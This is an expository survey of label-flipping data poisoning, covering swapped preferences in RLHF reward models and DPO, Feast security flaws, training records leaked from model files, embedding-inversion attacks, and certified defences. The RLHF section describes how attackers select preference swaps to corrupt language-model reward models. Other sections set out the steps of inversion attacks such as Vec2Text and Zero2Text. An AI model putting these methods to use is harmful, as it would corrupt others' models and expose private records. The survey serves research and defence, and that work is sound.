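Some attacks need no trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested one on a vehicle classifier by changing "truck" labels to "car". Flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, made the network classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so those 48 flips changed roughly one truck label in six.

Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack. Since trucks are rare, even a complete failure on them can lower overall accuracy by only about three percentage points. *Poisoned Acoustics* puts a drop of that size within the normal variation between training runs. But the results table shows no drop, so either the network already missed many trucks before the attack, or it improved on other vehicles by chance. Either way, an operator would need to check accuracy for each class to notice the attack.

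### Swapped preferences in reward models

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Flipping a preference label means swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" answers.

Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Suppose the score is linear in stored features, as in the BERT example, with weights θ, and write Δ for the features of A minus those of B. Let o be +1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. The loss for this pair is −log σ(oθ·Δ), and its gradient, which training uses to adjust θ, is −oΔσ(−oθ·Δ). Swapping the label flips the sign of o, so the gradient becomes +oΔσ(oθ·Δ). Since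 σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the swap changes the gradient by exactly oΔ, whatever the current weights are.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a similar result for simplified, log-linear models trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses preferences without a separate reward model. An attacker who wants to produce a particular model can calculate the total change in gradient required, then look for a set of swaps that adds up to it. The number of swaps must be at least the length of that total divided by 2β, where β is a training setting. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general. In a full neural network, the effect of each swap also depends on the current weights, so attacks planned this way may not work on a large language model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses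 the same property for defense, to calculate before training starts how much each possible swap could matter.

Other papers describe how an attacker might choose which labels to swap. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack meant to make a reward model favour long answers. The attacker finds pairs in which a swap would reward the longer answer, drops those that the original reward model scores very differently, and swaps the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform run by a malicious operator. The platform finds preferences on a chosen topic and swaps some or all of them before training the reward model, so a customer who supplies correct labels could still get a corrupted model.

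Random swaps have weaker effects that are easy to miss. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public preference dataset with up to half of the labels swapped at random. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a model based on DeBERTa, while a larger model based on Gemma-2-2B took 32.6%. But the DeBERTa model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped. An operator who tracks only accuracy may not notice how much the gap has shrunk.

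*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar resistance on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 75.7% when half were. A random label can still be right, so replacing half the labels with random ones does less harm than reversing half of them. Neither experiment shows how few swaps a careful attacker would need. The results for support vector machines and image networks suggest that deliberately chosen swaps could do much more damage than random ones.

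### Security flaws in Feast

Attackers may also reach stored labels through flaws in the feature store's software. NVD's *CVE-2026-56121* describes a flaw in Feast before version 0.63.0 that let an attacker run code on its registry server without logging in. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-56121* (2026). The server loaded code from a request before checking the sender's permissions, so restricting who may write labels could not have stopped the attack.

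*CVE-2026-18948*, from Croatia's computer emergency team CERT.hr, describes a related flaw with a severity score of 9.9. The flaw let attackers run code on Feast's feature server in its default configuration and could expose other customers' data on a shared system. An earlier flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-11157* (2026) lists for version 0.53.0, was harder to exploit because the attacker already had to be able to change certain configuration files.

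These entries describe software flaws, not attacks in which someone changed labels. An attacker who used one of these flaws to run code would have the same permissions as Feast's own account. If that account could write to the label store, the attacker could flip labels there, and the changes would appear to come from Feast.

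## What stored features reveal to those who can read them

An attacker who can run code on a feature store's server can read its contents as well as change them, and reading alone can do harm. Some model files contain training records in plain form. An attacker can also often recover part of the original text or image from its embedding, even though the embedding looks like meaningless numbers.

### Training records inside a model file

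A kernel support vector machine needs its support vectors to make predictions, so its file contains them. Suppose a hospital trains one to predict a disease from patients' ages, blood pressure and test results, then gives the file to another hospital. Each support vector is one patient's row of data, and the sign of its coefficient, read with the list of class names, gives that patient's diagnosis. Leaving out patients' names may not protect them, because someone who knows a patient's age and two or three test results can look for the matching row. Scaling the features doesn't hide them either, since anyone who uses the model needs the scaling constants to prepare new inputs.

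The file omits the reserve points, so it exposes only the borderline and unusual patients, who may be the easiest to recognise. A nearest-neighbour classifier exposes every patient in its store. A linear machine exposes no rows if its owner exports only the weights.

Saved models that contain training data are a practical problem for trusted research environments, secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data such as health records. Staff check every result before it leaves, but they are used to tables and graphs that a person can read. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, warn that a researcher could easily train a support vector machine without knowing that the saved file includes part of the dataset. Their interviews with 14 British and 6 international facilities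 found no mature process for checking models. A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a large model file.

Jefferson and colleagues recommend tighter control of support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers than of other models. They describe the main danger as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a known record was in the training data. This understates the danger for these two kinds of model, because anyone who has the model file can read training records directly from it.

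They also sort trained models into three groups under European data protection law: models that contain only anonymous data, models that may contain personal data with the names replaced, and models risky enough to need a contract that assigns responsibility for a breach. A support vector machine that stores rows of patient data would be hard to place in the anonymous group.

### Checking a model before its release

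SACRO-ML is a free Python package that helps trusted research environments decide whether to release a model. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works before and after training. Its versions of common models, including support vector machines, warn researchers about settings likely to expose data. The facility keeps its limits in a file that researchers can't edit. When a researcher asks to release a model, the package produces a report for the staff. It also detects settings changed without retraining the model.

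After training, the package runs simulated attacks. Its worst-case test for membership inference trains an attack model on the real model's outputs for its actual training and test records. A real attacker wouldn't have these, so the result is meant as an upper limit on the risk, including from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Another test hides one attribute of a record, such as a patient's smoking status, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. It then compares how often that value is correct for training records and for test records. If it is correct for 30% of training records and 20% of test records, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 counts as a leak, because the two rates would be equal if the model had learned only general patterns.

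All these attacks work from the model's outputs. A support vector machine could resist all of them and still have patients' rows in its file, so staff also need to check what the file contains.

### Releasing a support vector machine with added noise

For support vector machines, SACRO-ML also offers training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the released model. A randomised training procedure M has this property, for a chosen number ε, if

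Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible models and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. With ε = 0.1, replacing a patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. With ε = 1, it can multiply the probability by up to 2.72. A smaller ε therefore means stronger protection. Smith and colleagues write that facilities set a minimum value for ε, but a facility that wants to limit disclosure needs a maximum.

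An ordinary kernel machine can't meet this definition for any ε, because its file directly shows whether a given support vector was in the data. A linear machine can meet it if the owner adds noise to the weights. If the features are scaled so that no record is longer than 1, and the offset b is treated as the weight of an extra constant feature, training minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the losses. Replacing one record changes the slope of that total by at most 2C, and the term ½‖w‖² curves the total upward enough that the minimising w moves by at most 2C.

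The owner therefore releases w + v, where v is a random vector with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖v‖/2C). Moving w by 2C changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

The noise reduces accuracy. For an input of length 1 and a model with d weights, it typically changes the score by about (2C/ε)√(d + 1). A detector built on the EMBER2024 features has 2,569 weights, including the one for the offset. With C = 1 and ε = 1, the typical change is about 101, while a file on the margin has a score of 1 or −1, so the predictions would be close to random. With C = 0.001, the change falls to about 0.1, but the model also fits its training data less closely.

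Lowering C stops helping once it is so small that every record lies inside the margin, because every coefficient then equals C and the weights shrink as fast as the noise. At that point, if the two classes are equally large and their average feature vectors are a distance m apart, the difference between their average scores is nmε/(4√(d + 1)) times the noise in that difference, where n is the number of records. With m = 0.1 and ε = 1, this ratio is about 0.5 for 1,000 records and 490 for a million. A malware-detection company might hardly notice the loss of accuracy, while a hospital with a thousand patients and as many features could lose all useful accuracy.

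A kernel machine needs another step, because adding noise to its coefficients would leave the support vectors in the file. The owner can approximate the radial basis function kernel with random features, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), where each ω is a random vector drawn independently of the data. The owner then trains a linear machine on these features and adds noise to its weights, which gives a model with no support vectors. Using more random features approximates the kernel better, but it also increases d and therefore the noise.

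### Rebuilding text from its embedding

Embeddings are less exposed than support vectors because nobody can read them directly. Embedding inversion is the reconstruction of an input, or part of it, from its embedding. The best-known attack on text is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker has a stolen embedding, knows which network produced it, and can send that network other texts to get their embeddings. The attack works in three steps:

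1. The attacker collects embeddings for millions of public texts and trains a language model, the inverter, to write the text that belongs to a given embedding.
2. The attacker trains a second model, the corrector, to improve the inverter's attempts. Its input is the attempt, the attempt's embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two.
3. The inverter writes a first guess from the stolen embedding, and the corrector revises it. The attacker gets the embedding of each new guess and stops when the guesses no longer get closer to the target.

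At its best, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted it to two commercial networks, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and also ran it on GTR-base, an older open network. They trained on about 8.8 million web passages, which took roughly two and a half days on five graphics cards for each commercial network. They then attacked 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long, with at most five corrections per text. The table gives the share they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

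| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The low figures for GTR-base don't show that inversion has become harder since 2023, because the texts and attack settings were different. The 47.4% figure may partly reflect guessing, since many of the health-related texts have stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", and the experiment did not test how well the language model did without the embedding. These texts were also prompts about health, not patients' records. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which often matters more for privacy than an exact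 match.

### Attacks that need less data

Vec2Text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) needs far fewer. It trains a text generator on embeddings from the attacker's own network, then uses a small number of pairs from the victim's network to fit a matrix that converts the victim's embeddings into the kind the generator was trained on.

The attack in *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires neither training nor leaked pairs. A ready-made language model proposes possible next words. The attacker computes embeddings for the resulting sentences on their own network, and sends a selection of the sentences to the victim's network as well. The attacker compares the two sets of embeddings to fit a conversion matrix, which is refitted after each word. The attacker keeps the ten sentences that best combine natural wording with closeness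 to the stolen embedding, and moves on to the next word. With text-embedding-3-small, this took an average of 2,180 queries per text.

On web passages embedded with that network, Zero2Text scored 17.1 out of 100 on BLEU-2, which measures overlap in single words and word pairs. ALGEN scored 1.9 and Vec2Text 2.8. Kim and colleagues limited ALGEN and Vec2Text to 1,000 training pairs from an unrelated collection, so the comparison shows which attack works best for someone with little data. It did not test Vec2Text trained on millions of pairs.

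A low score can still mean a serious leak. In one example, Zero2Text recovered the name of a protocol, BACnet, and its use in building automation, though in different words from the original. That would be enough to reveal what a confidential document was about.

Each of these attacks requires access to more than the stolen embedding. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares published text attacks and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding network or a set of texts leaked with their embeddings. An operator with a private network could therefore make inversion harder by restricting who can query it. Limiting the number of queries may help less in future, because *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid the repeated queries that earlier attacks relied on.

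### Rebuilding pages and faces

Some document search systems divide an image of each page into about a thousand small patches and store one embedding per patch, in order from left to right and top to bottom. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) rebuilt pages from these embeddings. They could do this without querying the search system because its embedding network was public.

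The attack first identified the network that produced the stolen embeddings by comparing them with embeddings of other pages from 13 public networks. It picked the right network in all 26,000 tests. It then worked out the page's shape from the spacing at which similarity between embeddings peaks. This spacing gives the number of patches in a row, because patches directly above each other tend to have similar embeddings. This worked for 99.2% of pages. An image generator trained on about 683,000 public pages then drew each page from its embeddings.

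Text-recognition software could read 47.4% of the original words in the rebuilt pages, and 45.0% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. In one statistical table, chosen as a good example, 59 of 60 numbers were right. Returning the most similar public page instead of rebuilding one recovered 23.4% of the words, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. When Liu and colleagues searched the store with a rebuilt page, the original was the top result 98.4% of the time.

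Results depended heavily on the network. With a second network, the rebuilt pages contained only 7.9% of the original words, fewer than the most similar public page did. The original still came first in 70.2% of searches, so a rebuilt page may identify its source even if nobody can read it.

A face template is the embedding that a recognition network computes from a photograph. An attacker can train an image generator on pairs of photographs and templates to reconstruct faces from stolen templates. To impersonate someone, the attacker only needs an image whose embedding is close enough to the stored template for the system to accept it, even if the image isn't an accurate portrait. Victims can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password, but the operator can switch to a different network and compute new templates.

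### Noise, shuffling and encryption

A common protection is to add a little random noise to each embedding before storing or releasing it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number hardly affects searches, but it severely weakens Vec2Text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a setting where the network adds fresh noise to everything it returns, so both the target embedding and the embedding of each guess are noisy. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the noise added to one embedding has a length of about 0.28, and the difference between two such noise vectors has a length of about 0.39. As the guesses improve, this noise dominates the difference that the corrector is trying to reduce.

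Their attack removes some of the noise first. The attacker has no clean embeddings to learn from, but a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate makes them unnecessary. If y is a noisy embedding of d numbers, σ the standard deviation of the noise and h(y) the cleaned version, the expected squared error of h(y) equals the expected value of

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where div h(y) measures how strongly the output of h follows small changes in its input. Everything in this formula can be computed from noisy embeddings alone. The attacker does need to know σ, but ten queries with the same text are enough to estimate it to within about 1%.

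The table gives the scores on GTR-base, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. Word overlap combines how many of the original words the attack recovers with how many of the words it outputs are correct.

| Attack | BLEU | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| The same Vec2Text on noisy embeddings | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 58.1 |
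| Wang and colleagues' attack on noisy embeddings | 48.8 | 77.2 |

So cleaning the embeddings undid most of the protection. With twice as much noise, the attack still scored 39.7 on BLEU. Adding more noise will eventually make searches return the wrong records.

Kim and colleagues tested stronger noise, including two methods based on a form of differential privacy. With one of these methods, the strongest setting cut the score on ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, from 25.6 to 13.8, while the weakest left it at 25.1. They conclude that such defences are insufficient, though the strongest setting nearly halved the score. Even that setting gave a weak formal guarantee. It used ε = 384 for embeddings of 1,536 numbers, under a definition that multiplies ε by the distance between two embeddings. For two texts whose embeddings are 0.1 apart, the probability of a given output may therefore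 differ between them by a factor of up to e³⁸.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways to protect the embeddings of document pages without adding noise. Shuffling stores a page's embeddings in random order, which doesn't affect the search results. Pooling merges similar embeddings, which also saves space.

| What the store holds | Words recovered | Original page ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| All embeddings in order | 47.4% | 98.4% |
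| Shuffled embeddings | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled embeddings, after the attacker restores the order | 23.1% | 93.5% |
| A third as many embeddings, after pooling | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| A ninth as many embeddings, after pooling | 8.1% | 0.5% |

Shuffling failed because each embedding still contains traces of its patch's position. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict that position and put the embeddings back in approximate order. Pooling resisted the attack much better, and even stronger pooling kept 97.8% of the search quality. But Liu and colleagues did not try to work out where the merged embeddings belonged on the page, and an attack that did might recover more.

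Encryption protects a stolen copy of the database if the thief doesn't have the key. It does much less against someone who takes over the running server, because ordinary similarity search needs the decrypted embeddings. Methods that search encrypted embeddings directly would close this gap, but Liu and colleagues list them among the protections they did not test. They advise guarding the embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves.

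### Features intercepted between a device and a server

Features can also leak in transit. In some systems, a camera or other small device computes the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting features to a server, which computes the rest. In *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can intercept these features but can't inspect either part of the network.

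The features are sent as one long list of numbers, so the attacker first uses simple statistics to recover their original arrangement in rows, columns and channels. The attacker then trains a substitute network to produce the same features. Small changes to an input that fool the substitute often fool the real network too, and Rossolini and colleagues report that this was far more likely when the substitute was trained on intercepted features.

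This attack changes neither labels nor stored data, so even perfect label integrity wouldn't stop it. Encrypting the connection would hide the features from an eavesdropper, but not from someone who controls the device or the server.

### Reading the store to choose which labels to flip

An attacker who can read a support vector machine's file can calculate the effect of flipping each label stored in it. For a linear classifier fitted by least squares to stored embeddings, the attacker can work out, without seeing the labels, which flips before retraining would have the greatest effect. The size of the change in a score, 2|zᵢᵀA⁻¹z|, depends only on the embeddings, from which the matrix A is computed, and the label determines only the direction.

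An attacker may need only a sample of the stored embeddings. If the store is large, A computed from a random tenth of them is close to the full matrix multiplied by one tenth, so the records in the sample keep almost the same ranking. The Black-Hole Attack of Li and colleagues also worked with only a tenth of the stored embeddings.

In a database that contains only embeddings and labels, an attacker may not know which records concern a particular person or product. Inverting the embeddings to recover even a few words from each could be enough to find the records whose labels are worth changing.

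### Flipping labels to expose a record

Flipped labels can also help an attacker who can't read the store. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 5 stores malicious and benign files, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain malicious file is among them. If the five other stored files nearest to it are all labelled "malicious", a query with that file returns "malicious" whether or not the file is stored.

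Now the attacker flips the labels of the nearest, second-nearest and fifth-nearest of those files. If the target file is not in the store, the vote is three to two for "benign". If it is, it replaces the fifth-nearest file in the vote, which becomes three to two for "malicious". The attacker can then tell from a single query whether the file is there. Flipping all five labels wouldn't work, because the output would be "benign" in both cases.

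Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues introduced this kind of attack for neural networks in *Truth Serum* (2022). They added mislabelled copies of the target to the training data. A network trained only on those copies learns the wrong label confidently, while one also trained on the real record gets conflicting evidence, so their outputs for the target differ clearly. On CIFAR-10, eight mislabelled copies raised the share of training records the attacker could identify from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker who can only flip existing labels would need to find records very similar to the target, which may not exist.

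That attack relied on the network's confidence in each class. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) extended it to systems that return only a label. With too many mislabelled copies, that label no longer reveals whether the real record was in the training data, because the network gives the wrong label either way, as it does after five flips in the nearest-neighbour example. The attack therefore adjusts the number of copies for each target.

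Simulated attacks on a model trained with correct labels could miss the privacy risk from flipped labels. Differential privacy covers this risk because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including those with wrong labels. If ε = 1 and an attacker wrongly flags 0.1% of the records outside the training data, they can correctly identify at most 0.27% of the records in it, however many labels they flip.

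## Training methods that detect or tolerate wrong labels

Differential privacy also limits the harm from false labels, but the limit quickly becomes too loose to help as the number of flips grows. If changing one record can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε, changing r records can multiply it by up to e^(rε), a factor of about 22,000 for ε = 1 and ten flips. Other methods deal with false labels directly by correcting them before training, training a model that depends less on each label, or proving that a given number of flips could not have changed a prediction.

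### Relabelling examples by their neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* presents a greedy attack and a defence that corrects labels before training. For each training example, the defence finds the k nearest other examples. If the fraction that share the most common label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the example gets that label. The defender can repeat this until no label changes. The method relies on harmful flips usually being far from the decision boundary, where most neighbours still have the right label.

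The experiments used a linear classifier and three datasets of breast cancer records, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam. Flipping 20 of the 100 training labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

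These experiments used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so every example took its neighbours' majority label. A higher threshold preserved slightly more accuracy when there was no attack but corrected fewer false labels. The defence also needs trusted examples for choosing k. The experiments used 100, as many as were in the training set, and few operators could check that large a share of their data.

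Relabelling fails when the flips are clustered. Suppose k = 5 and an attacker flips the labels of six malicious files that are closer to each other than to anything else. Each file's five nearest neighbours are the other five, all now labelled "benign", so the defence keeps all six false labels. If another malicious file nearby has three of the six among its five nearest neighbours, the defence changes its correct label to "benign" too. The experiments did not test clustered flips, and the paper leaves attacks with coordinated examples to future work.

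The same rule can erase a rare class even without an attack. If a collection has only three files from a new malware family, each one's five nearest neighbours may be the other two and three benign files. The rule then relabels all three malware files as benign, and the next detector learns to classify that family as benign.

The defence also depends on which embeddings are used to measure distance. Dey and Islam found that images with flipped labels hardly stood out from their neighbours in the embeddings of a network trained on those labels, so a defender should compute the embeddings without using the suspect labels.

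Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems* that relabelling by neighbours also fails where the classes overlap. They tested this on three collections of Android apps. Their attack divides the apps into two clusters and flips the label of any app that is closer, on average, to the other cluster. Such apps tend to lie between the clusters, where neighbours are more likely to have different labels, so the attack probably targets a weak point of the older defence.

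One defence by Taheri and colleagues trains three models on trusted examples and uses them to predict every training label. Two of the models spread known labels to similar apps, and the third is a neural network. A vote among the three predictions and the existing label determines the corrected label. Taheri and colleagues report up to 19% better accuracy than with relabelling by neighbours. But their trusted set was a third the size of the training set, and the neural network was already a malware detector trained only on trusted labels. An operator judging the defence would want to know how much using the suspect data improved accuracy over that network alone.

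Another approach measures how each example affects the classifier's accuracy and removes those that lower it. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* notes that this works in some cases but scales poorly, since it tests every example. It may also miss a cluster of flips, because removing one of six similar mislabeled examples changes the model very little.

### Training that expects some wrong labels

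Instead of looking for false labels, a defender can make the model rely less on each one. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a way to do this for support vector machines in the same 2011 paper as their attack. Training chooses the coefficients that maximise

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

so the labels enter this quantity only as products yᵢyⱼ. Suppose each stored label is wrong with probability μ, independently of the others. The expected product of two true labels is then (1 − 2μ)² times the product of the stored ones. If i and j are the same example, the product is 1 whether or not the label is wrong.

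The robust machine therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 when μ = 0.1. With the radial basis function kernel, this is the same as multiplying the whole matrix by 0.64 and subtracting 0.18 Σᵢ αᵢ² from the quantity that training maximises. The subtracted term is 0.72 for one coefficient of 2, but 0.36 for two coefficients of 1. Training therefore tends to spread the weight over more examples, which limits the effect of a single false label.

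The method's main weakness is that it assumes errors are independent, while crafted flips all push the boundary the same way. Spreading the weight may still help against them, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The defender also has to guess μ, and too high a value makes the machine ignore useful labels. At μ = 0.5, the factor is zero and the similarity between examples has no effect on training.

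Adversarial training prepares the model for label flips chosen by an attacker. During training, a simulated attacker flips labels that would do a lot of damage, and the model learns from the altered data. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach published a defence of this kind in 2025. Finding the worst set of flips is NP-hard, so any practical simulation has to approximate it, and a real attacker may find flips that the simulation left out.

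Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, criticise label cleaning and adversarial training for relying on rules of thumb that fail against an attacker who knows the defence. The supporting studies they cite were published between 2017 and 2022, so none tested the 2025 method. Still, a defence that has withstood every known attack may fail against a new one, which is the main reason for seeking proofs of robustness.

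### Voting over randomly flipped labels

A certificate for training labels guarantees that changing any r or fewer of them would not change the model's output. This is useful even if the labels are already corrupted, because if an attacker has flipped no more than r of them, training on the true labels would have produced the same output. That output may still be wrong, since models trained on true labels also make mistakes.

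Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) obtained such certificates in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* by adding noise to the labels. Suppose we flip each training label with probability q, train a classifier, record its output for a new input, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier outputs the most frequent class, and p is the share of runs that produce that class.

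An attacker who changes r labels also changes how likely each set of noisy labels is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q) in this case. It follows that the winning class stays the same as long as

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q))

The table gives the number of flips this formula certifies.

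| Winning share p | q = 0.4 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 76 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,411 | 65 | 25 |

For a given share p of trained classifiers that agree, the certificate covers more flips when there is more noise. But noise also makes the classifiers disagree more, which lowers p. With little noise, a useful certificate requires a p too close to 1 to measure by training real classifiers.

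Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a linear classifier to fixed embeddings with least squares, which makes its score a weighted sum of the training labels. When the labels are flipped at random, the score is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. This gives a lower bound on p without random training runs, so the certificate holds with certainty. The method requires embeddings that the attacker's labels did not influence.

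One experiment used Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, with embeddings from a network trained on other ImageNet images. Against an undefended network, a fairly simple attack could change the output for more than 99% of test images with at most 23 label flips per image. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was guaranteed to label 81.3% of the test images correctly after any 23 flips. By the formula, each of those guarantees requires p to be within about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ of 1.

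On CIFAR-10, the classifier was certifiably correct on half the test images for up to 175 flips, and it did better than guessing for up to 427 flips, or about 0.9% of the training labels. Both figures apply to an attacker who can choose a different set of flips for each image. A real attacker has to use one set for all images, so the total damage would probably be smaller.

On handwritten ones and sevens, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean data was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Noise may not explain all of the difference, because the undefended network had learned from ones and sevens, while the smoothed classifier used embeddings from a network trained on the other eight digits. On film reviews, raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered accuracy only from 79.11% to 78.96%.

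### Voting over separate parts of the data

Partition aggregation also uses a vote, but without random noise. The operator divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and outputs the class with the most votes. Since each label belongs to only one part, one flip can change at most one model's vote.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 for "malicious". At worst, each flip moves one vote to "benign". Nine flips then leave the vote at 26 to 24, so they cannot change the output. A tenth can produce a 25 to 25 tie, so the certificate is nine flips if ties go to "benign" and ten if they go to "malicious". The calculation is the same as for the nearest-neighbour certificates, with models in place of neighbours.

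The operator has to assign examples to parts without looking at their labels, because otherwise one flip could move examples between parts and change several models. Levine and Feizi's 2021 method sorts the data by features alone, and it can learn embeddings from all the examples as long as it doesn't use their labels.

More parts allow a larger winning margin but leave each model with less to learn from. Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 1,000 models gives each model 50 images, or about five per class. The count is also pessimistic because it assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a model's vote.

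Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace that assumption with a calculation. Their method, EnsembleCert, takes the number of flips needed to make each model choose each class and finds the fewest flips that would change enough votes. If each of the 35 models in the example needed at least four flips, the attacker would have to change the votes of ten or eleven models, which would take at least 40 or 44 flips. The certificate would rise from nine or ten flips to 39 or 43.

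### Exact counts for very wide networks

EnsembleCert requires the number of flips it takes to change each model's vote, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate it with a second method, ScaLabelCert. This method relies on a mathematical result that a network with infinitely wide layers, trained with the right loss, gives the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a small change to the network's weights would affect its outputs for both in similar ways.

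Retraining a support vector machine normally changes its coefficients, so finding the most harmful flips is a hard search problem. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples. ScaLabelCert avoids the search by choosing a very small C. If

C · Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1 for every training example i

then every coefficient equals C, whatever the labels are. This is because the quantity that training maximises never falls as a coefficient rises, so each coefficient goes up to its limit. With the radial basis function kernel, whose values never exceed 1, a C of one divided by the number of training examples is always small enough.

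Retraining after a flip then leaves all the coefficients unchanged, so the new machine is the old one with one sign reversed. Flips before retraining therefore have the same effect as flips in storage, and ScaLabelCert can use the same count for both to find the smallest number of flips that changes a prediction. With several classes, it makes a similar count for each possible rival class.

With the earlier example's points at −3, −1, +1 and +3 and a linear kernel, C = 1/24 is small enough. For the input x = 1, the four labels contribute 3, 1, 1 and 3 to the score, in units of C, for a total of 8. Changing the output requires flipping labels that contribute more than 4 in total. No single label does, but the two outer ones contribute 6, so the output is certified against one flip. In the earlier version, a single flip at −3 made every output positive because that machine had an offset b,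 absent in ScaLabelCert, which let its boundary move away from 0.

The method also works for very wide networks trained with a regression loss. These networks behave like least-squares classifiers with the same kernel. Their scores are already weighted sums of the labels, so they do not use C. Instead, a parameter λ penalises large weights.

The best-known result uses this version on CIFAR-10. With λ = 100 and ten parts, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips, counting only correctly classified images. With 1,000 parts, the median was 173. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe this as up to 26.5% more certified flips than the older approach, with a hundredth as many parts. The gap was wider on handwritten digits, at 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

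Whether more parts help depends on how strongly the models are regularised. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the certified number of flips rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. A model with so little regularisation can change its vote after a few flips, so it helps to have many models. A heavily regularised model already resists flips, and training it on a small part of the data weakens it. In several experiments, one model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a single model still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's results ended at 500.

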